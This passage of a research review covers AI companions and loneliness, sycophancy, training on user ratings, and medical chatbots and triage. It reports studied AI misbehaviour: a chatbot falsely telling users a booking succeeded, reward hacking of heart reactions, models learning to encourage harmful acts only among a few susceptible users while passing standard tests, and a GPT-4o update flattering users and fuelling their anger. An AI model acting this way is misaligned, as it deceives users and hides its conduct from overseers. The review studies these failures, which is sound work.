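| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, 21 days | Word games | No different |

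All of these are randomised trials, so they can show cause and effect. In France, besides affecting loneliness, the AI conversations lowered life satisfaction, increased depressed feelings and led people to eat more dinners alone, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might sometimes prolong brooding and make a person less inclined to go out or call somebody.

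The short and long studies may both be right, because a chatbot can make people feel better after each conversation without making them less lonely over time. In the Canadian trial, students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but they were no less lonely two weeks later. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, but people were more willing to return sympathy to a fellow student. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that AI companions may lack a chance for users to give support as well as receive it.

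These trials leave out the people with the best reason to use a companion. Most recruited ordinary adults or students and told them to chat. Real users have usually gone looking for company, and students have plenty of people nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, the Canadian study's senior author, thinks companions could still help more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but people often join such programmes when they feel at their worst, and some would have improved without the chatbot. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions, although this too is an association.

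A lonely person considering an AI companion can reasonably expect it to make some evenings easier. The trials give her little reason to expect that a month of daily use will leave her less lonely, and some reason to fear it will leave her lonelier if the chats replace dinners with friends. Nobody yet knows whether daily use helps or harms someone who has no friends to see.

### What remains when the product is taken away

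The most direct way to tell reliance from dependence is to remove the product and see what the person has left. Distress alone doesn't show dependence, since a woman who uses a wheelchair would also be distressed to lose it, but she would still have her friends and her job. If a person stops using an AI companion and finds that she has also lost friends she had when she started, the product has been taking something away from her while it helped.

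Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran this test on 625 active ChatGPT users, randomly assigning them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI.

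Of these people, 84.4% said they used AI mostly for productivity, which suggests they weren't romantically attached to it. Some explained that without it they had asked other people for help. Asking a colleague about a spreadsheet is also a small social contact, and ChatGPT had been replacing such contacts. The trade may still be worthwhile for someone who finishes work an hour earlier, particularly if she spends that hour with her children.

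The experiment shows causation, but participants knew they were abstaining, and may have deliberately seen friends more or expected to feel better. The volunteers were also people willing to go two weeks without AI. The woman who misses work when her app is down probably wouldn't sign up, so this kind of trial is likely to miss the most dependent users.

Guingrich and Graziano tried a gentler version, ending their trial and asking people four weeks later whether they had carried on. Of the 65 who replied in each group, 14 had kept talking to Replika (22%) and 40 had kept playing word games (62%). Only six were still using Replika when asked. This is good evidence against the idea that companions hook most people who try them. It also shows why continued use is a poor measure of dependence, since more people kept up the word games and few would worry about a daily crossword habit. But fewer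 than 80 people in the Replika group finished the trial, so it could easily have missed rare, severe reactions.

People also leave companions they chose for themselves. Of the 439 people in the second Character.AI survey, 108 had stopped using the service. Intensive users were more likely to have stayed, but people who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to have stayed than others.

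People can try the test at home by not using the chatbot for two weeks and noticing what is harder, what is easier and whom they call, but it isn't suitable for everyone. Someone who uses a chatbot to get through suicidal thoughts shouldn't stop abruptly to find out whether she needs it. It would be safer for her to add other support first, such as a weekly call with a friend or an appointment with a clinician, and then see whether she uses the chatbot less.

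### Building support without dependence

The simplest step for developers is to make their models less relationship-seeking. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and liked them more as the weeks went by. Less warmth may also mean less flattery. As λ rose from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. But among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

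This is a hard choice commercially because the 11-point engagement advantage appears in the first conversation and takes weeks to shrink.

Another approach is to keep the warmth and check each reply for signs that it encourages dependence. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a system that estimates how vulnerable the user is, drafts five replies and picks the one with the highest score, *U*:

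U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

The ratings come from four small AI models. A reply such as "You don't need anyone else, just ask me" should score badly on dependency, and one that helps the user list her own options should score well on autonomy. On 200 test conversations, the average score was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary trained model.

Most of that gain came from coercion, which fell from 2.05 to 1.89 and accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement after weighting. Dependency fell only from 2.33 to 2.30, about a tenth of the improvement. The same four models chose the replies and then scored them, which favours the system, and the conversations were synthetic. In a check that Manir and Oates describe as a pilot, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14, only slightly more than the 12 expected by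 chance.

Dependence usually develops over weeks, so a system that scores one reply at a time may not detect it. The same "You'll be fine" that is kind before an interview is less kind as the fortieth reassurance of the day. Products that deliver a course of therapy have an advantage because they can measure symptoms and plan for treatment to end. A companion or general assistant would need another way to detect that a user's need for it is growing while her life isn't improving.

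Zhang and colleagues suggest judging AI companions by how they affect users' relationships, and designing some to join in conversations with partners, relatives or friends. This fits the Canadian finding that students gained more from each other than from a chatbot, but it is still a proposal. The approach could also become meddlesome, because an adult may prefer an evening with an app to one with her family. Manir and Oates count both overprotection and dependence as failures.

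Suppose the woman who no longer rings her sister tells the app about a bad day at work, and the app answers her and then asks whether she has told her sister. If she has said that she misses those calls, the question may help her start ringing again. If she stopped because her sister belittles her, the suggestion is a bad one, and the app should drop the subject once she explains.

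## User approval: why satisfaction does not settle the question

People can like a chatbot's answer because it helped them or because it was pleasant to read, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which. Companies routinely ask users to rate answers or choose between two of them, and train new models partly on the responses. Asking users is still the simplest way to find out whether an app is good for them, because they know things that no researcher does. A woman who talks through each day with an app, for example, knows what her evenings were like before she used it.

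### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations could disempower people by their definition, and then checked whether users liked such conversations. They sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. For privacy, AI models read the transcripts, in three steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or 7.35%.
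2. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also rated four factors that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, reliance and vulnerability.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the harm had happened.

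A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Opus gave this rating to 0.076% of the sample, or about one conversation in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but both still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

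The rates differ widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks Claude about her marriage.

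To check the ratings, the researchers compared 350 ratings from 50 conversations with human labels. Opus matched the human label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential.

Small rating errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly given a severe rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would have produced about 1,100 false alarms, and a check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that uncommon. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The contrast between relationships and software is more reliable because it is too large for modest rating errors to explain.

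### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they explain why by comparing it to a patient's dependence on her doctor. She relies on him for prescriptions and for much of what she knows about her illness, so he could do her a lot of harm, but whether he does depends on how he treats her. A transcript can show that someone let Claude decide whether her boyfriend was "toxic", but it usually can't show what she really values or what she did next.

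Sometimes users reported what happened next. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Another 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against her values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and that she later regretted. The researchers found no such signs for value judgments.

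The researchers think these figures are too low, since someone who loses a friend over a message may never come back to tell Claude about it. But the figures could also be too high. The researchers checked this part of the method on only a handful of clear examples, and an AI that reads one side of a story can't find out whether a user's husband is lying to her.

A single transcript also can't show whether the user had the same belief a month earlier, whether she asked her sister for a second opinion, or what she would have done without Claude. Even a trend across many transcripts is hard to interpret. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

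### Conversations that users liked

To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated thumbs up more often than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when value judgments or actions seemed to have gone wrong, and users in those conversations often expressed regret. So ratings dropped only when users had noticed that something was wrong. A person who has just become convinced that her colleagues are spying on her has no reason to give a low rating to an assistant that agreed with her.

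The high ratings don't prove that people prefer the harmful part. Each rating covered a whole conversation, which may have helped the user in other ways, and nobody knows how that user would have rated a more careful answer. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the high ratings could reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

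### What happens when developers train on approval

If raters prefer agreement even slightly, training can turn that preference into a much larger change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human ratings.) They consider a user who has stated a false belief, and a model that may agree or correct her. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer gets one score and every correcting answer gets another, and then

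odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

Here the gap is how much higher agreement scores than correction, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the untrained model agrees 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and the gap is 1. With β = 1, the odds rise to 0.68, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. A model that initially agreed only once in 1,000 answers would agree fewer than three times in 1,000 at β = 1, so a model that reliably gives the right answer before this training is much less affected.

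Real scores vary from answer to answer, and a few flattering replies with very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps favouring agreement were common in their experiments and changed the models' behaviour. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more frequent.

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-ups alone, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether an ordinary preference model, which scores answers during training, would favour disempowering ones. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to draw such answers, such as one where the user asks Claude to settle a moral question for her, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then applied best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest.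 A larger N selects more strongly for answers the model scores highly.

Suppose half of all answers are disempowering and a preference model picks one of N = 4 answers. If it avoids disempowering answers whenever possible, it will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens one time in 16. If it favors them whenever possible, it will pick one 15 times in 16. If its scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the rate will stay at half for any N.

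The ordinary preference model, much like the indifferent one, did not substantially change the rate. This is a better result than the thumbs-up data might suggest. But developers had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still gave users little protection. The result is uncertain because the AI grader was noisy. It sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best".

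### Targeting the few

An average can also hide differences in how a model treats people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in a simulation. The researchers started with a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had other AI models play users who gave it thumbs up or down, and retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

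In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. A few rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users favoured encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

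The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users their ticket was booked when the booking tool had failed. When the researchers had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

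Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they acknowledge that most people wouldn't rate answers as those users did, but their argument requires only that a small minority would. Two companies have since described what happened when they trained on ratings from real users.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to one of its messages. Users did this for about one message in 1,000, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers added the model's score to the usual ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving this score a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and tripling the weight increased them by 28%.

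Helpfulness and safety scores fell, although Han and colleagues considered the loss acceptable at the smaller weight. The chatbot also became more bubbly. When the researchers weighted hearts too heavily, it repeatedly ended messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The predictor also gave lower scores to some proper refusals of dangerous requests, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

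OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

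The release decision also depended on user approval. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. It now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. Anthropic also tests its models for sycophancy and reports having reduced it. Neither Meta nor OpenAI described the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues found, but both companies relied on averages, which wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

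### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery would matter less if people discounted it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do so in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

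The Decoder describes one of these posts, whose writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing advice that endorsed the person's conduct with advice that disapproved of it. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. Those who talked to the endorsing model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum. In an analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted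 fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing advice.

People also preferred the endorsing advice. They rated it 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

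The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, which matters because part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody established who had been right, so some participants may have owed no apology. Participants also reported what they intended to do, not what they did.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral comparison and found smaller effects. In an additional test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. The main experiment, however, lasted three weeks. It assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to have no AI conversations.

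By the end, people who used the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seemed less rewarding by comparison because the AI made users feel understood with so little effort. The difference is small, and the conversations covered topics where agreement was likely to be unwise, such as neglecting sleep. But the difference appeared in ordinary adults, and users of the sycophantic model had rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group had.

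When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful. This suggests that many people choose a pleasant adviser over a useful one even when they can tell the difference.

### Consent, regret and reflection

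Some ways of asking a user what she thinks are better than a button at the end of a chat. They differ in when she answers and how much she knows at the time.

A user gives informed consent when she agrees to use a product after learning what it does and how it may harm her. This respects her right to decide, but nobody can yet tell her what a year of daily chats will do, because most trials last only weeks. Trying the alternatives doesn't fully inform her either. The 500 people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues had tried three styles, which is more than most customers do, but nobody had told them that the one they liked might make their friends seem less satisfying. Sharma and colleagues suggest standard comparisons of the values that different models express, so that people at least know what kind of adviser they are choosing.

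Regret comes after the person has seen some of the results. It is useful evidence, and the low ratings from people who regretted their messages suggest that users will report it. But it misses any harm the user hasn't recognised. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs during their conversations with Claude went on believing them. Regret can also be misplaced. A woman who takes a job after careful advice may regret it when the firm closes six months later, although the advice was good and the decision was her own.

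A user endorses a use of AI on reflection if she would still approve of it given the relevant facts and some distance from it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, adopts a version of this test and accepts forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support while showing that it cares whether she has other people to turn to.

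This is the best of the three tests, because it can account for her values and for facts she didn't have at the time. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a developer that guesses what users would endorse may conclude that they would endorse its existing product. And reflection doesn't help if the use has damaged the beliefs she relies on when she reflects. A man whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy could think about it for a month and become even more grateful. His endorsement doesn't mean much until he has information from outside the conversation, such as from his brother or his doctor.

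It is therefore better, where possible, to ask people than to guess. When they are asked matters, since the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became less appealing over four weeks. The woman with the app could answer after two weeks without it, while looking at a note of how she used to spend her evenings. If she still says she prefers the app, that is much stronger evidence than her thumbs-ups were. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users, and that developers could train on long-term outcomes. Both would be slower and more expensive than counting clicks.

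### The charge of paternalism

A satisfied adult may find this insulting. If she likes the app, it seems arrogant for researchers to tell her that a better-informed version of herself would disagree. Critics can reasonably suspect paternalism here, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good.

The charge is fair against some of the measurements. In the best-of-N test, a direct answer to a question about values could count as disempowering, while an answer that sent the user back to her own values did not. But a person who asks a friend "Was I wrong to say that?" usually wants the friend's opinion and would be annoyed to get the question back. Askell and Carlsmith list lecturing, needless warnings and condescension among the faults Claude should avoid, and want it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

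The charge is weaker where the problem is a false belief. An assistant that tells a man there is no good evidence for a plot he believes in does not change his values, and it gives him a better chance of acting on them. The same is true when it points out how a quarrel might look to the other person, since he can still decide not to apologise.

Developers also can't avoid choosing on users' behalf. A company that trains its chatbot on heart clicks imposes the preferences of the people who click them on everyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that because so many people choose flattery, offering a choice of styles won't be enough, and developers should reduce flattery in the model itself. That would deny a majority of their participants the version they preferred. The best defence of this proposal is that people mostly valued feeling understood, and an assistant can be understanding without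 always agreeing. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone alone made no clear difference to whether people felt in the right. It is still unclear whether people would like a warm assistant that disagrees with them as much as one that doesn't.

A harder case is an adult who knows all this and wants to defer anyway. Suppose a man finds everyday decisions exhausting and lets an assistant choose his meals, clothes and weekend plans. He knows it makes mistakes, overrules it now and then, and after a year says he has more energy for his work and his children. It would be absurd to make him choose his own meals for the sake of his autonomy. A rater who saw his transcripts might well mark them as severe, because he hands over many decisions in different parts of his life. But if the choices suit him, he isn't disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, which doesn't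 count deference as harmful in itself. They are mainly worried about cases without informed consent or safeguards.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to forgive his father, and says he will do whatever it decides. People have long taken such questions to a priest or an older sister, and refusing to answer would treat him as a child. But his sister has known him all his life and will be at the next family dinner, while the assistant knows only what he has typed. It could ask what he wants from his father now, give an honest opinion with its reasons, and say how little it knows about the situation. Then, if he follows the advice, he has made a decision he can later explain to himself.

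His consent would count for less if he were in the middle of a breakdown. Sharma and colleagues think that a person's immediate safety should then come before concerns about empowerment. He would also need to consent again if the company replaced the model with one that gave different advice. He agreed to rely on a model whose tendencies he had learned over a year, and he can't decide whether to trust the new one unless someone tells him about the change.

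## Medicine: advice for patients and support for clinicians

Doctors can often agree on what was wrong with a patient and how soon the patient needed care. Researchers can therefore test whether a chatbot helps by comparing how many people reach the right decision with and without it, instead of relying on whether users liked the advice.

### Why people do worse than the model they are using

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others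 had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally turn to at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
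| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | Better | No clear difference |

People were less likely to name a relevant condition with a chatbot than with their usual methods. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

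People told the models too little, which was part of the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message left out important details in 16 of them. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition about 66% to 73% of the time, well below their rate with the full scenario.

People also failed to use correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people then put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better at picking good suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct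 advice to seek emergency care.

Patients may have little basis for judging a chatbot's answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some chatbots' answers clearly above others, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. The sample was tiny, but a participant in the UK study gave a similar impression, explaining a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots asked how confident they were gave high ratings 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that they wrongly rated as less urgent.

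The participants in the UK study weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can describe what she feels instead of what she has read, and she has a stronger reason to get the answer right, though she may also be too frightened to think clearly. The experiment also took place in autumn 2024, so the models it tested are old. Newer ones would probably do better when given the scenarios directly, but the models' medical knowledge was not the main problem. Developers can't safely use simulated patients to check whether that problem has gone away. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

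### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Doctors ask about important symptoms that patients may not think to mention. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested whether a chatbot does better if it also leads the interview. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four gathered more information, using either standard questions from medical training or questions that the model chose.

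Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether a clinician had diagnosed them, and checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's five suggestions. The four versions that asked more questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Chatbots that ask more questions could therefore avoid much of the information loss that Bean and colleagues found.

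In 517 of these cases, clinicians read the conversations and made their own lists of likely diagnoses. The odds that the chatbot's list included the right diagnosis were 2.56 times those for a clinician's list. But the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, listen to a patient's chest or notice that he looked grey. The result shows that the chatbot was better at diagnosing from a written conversation, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would do better than a clinician in an appointment.

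The study also measured only whether the chatbot's list was right. It did not test whether users understood the list or made better decisions because of it, and many participants in the UK study had ignored a correct suggestion.

### Recognising an emergency

For someone at home with worrying symptoms, knowing how soon to get help may matter more than knowing what the condition is. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage, and recommending less urgent care than a patient needs is called under-triage. A chatbot can only give advice, while an emergency dispatcher can also send an ambulance.

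OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and in July began opening it to users across the US, who can connect their medical records. Apple released a health chatbot in November as part of a research study (ABC News, *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study*, 2026). One man has sued OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*, 2026).

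*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of ChatGPT Health. The test used 60 cases written for the study, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to an emergency department at once. In 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of its answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home.

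But the 64 answers came from only four cases and two diagnoses, a worsening asthma attack (28 of the 33 errors) and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In another 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care every time, so the error rate of about half doesn't apply to emergencies in general. It did badly in cases where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. In one asthma case, it correctly identified a sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted it because he was "still speaking in full sentences".

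Reassurance from family or friends also affected the advice. In borderline cases, it raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%, though most of the changed answers were still acceptable. More worryingly, a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the case described only symptoms, but in none when the case also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

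In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected that the test was unlike ordinary use, since patients don't usually ask a chatbot for a single letter from A to D and forbid it to ask questions. They ran the same 60 cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording and the form of the answer. The table gives the rate of under-triage for the four emergency cases.

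| | Model had to pick a letter | Model answered in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

The models scored much worse when they could answer freely, but their advice was better than the 50% suggests. Every prose answer counted as an error still told the patient to get care the same day. Many also explained when to go straight to the emergency department, for instance if a glucose reading was high. The scoring had only four levels, so this advice counted as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In real use, the patient could check her glucose and reply with the reading, and the chatbot could then send her to hospital.

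This is a strong objection to the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test that product, and their conversations also ended after one answer, so nobody knows how many patients would have checked their glucose. The asthma patient with no test results got advice short of emergency care in most answers, whatever the format. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers thought that level of urgency was appropriate, but the physicians who set the original standard did not, which makes the case a poor test of a chatbot.

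Newer models still make some of these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of its answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The exact rates are uncertain because each is based on only 50 answers.

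According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health advise people to seek medical care directly for worsening or worrying symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state. This is sensible, because in these cases an unnecessary trip usually does far less harm than a delay. The researchers don't advise people to give up such tools.

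### Interviews before an appointment

A chatbot's mistakes are less dangerous if a clinician will soon see the patient. Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants his patients to use ChatGPT Health as long as they show him the conversation (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). He can then notice if a patient left out something important. Some hospitals have tested chatbots that interview patients before an appointment and send the clinician a summary.

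*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Patients in the PreA group also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), but they knew they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings.

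The chatbot interview took about three and a half minutes, so patients spent more time overall explaining their problem. Doctors saved just over a minute per patient, even after reading the summary, which could make the extra time worthwhile in a crowded hospital. Doctors who took part saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues who didn't, though this comparison wasn't randomized. The main outcomes didn't include patients' health, so the trial can't show whether the shorter consultations were as good medically.

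*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's experimental system AMIE in Boston with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments. A physician watched every conversation, ready to interrupt if it became unsafe, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

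The clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so their own diagnoses weren't independent of it. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. The study had no control group, so it couldn't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes plans for a randomised study that may show this by testing the technology with patients of Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

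### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

AI can also help patients who never talk to it. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the appointment. It shows a green signal if it detects no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one.

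Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said.

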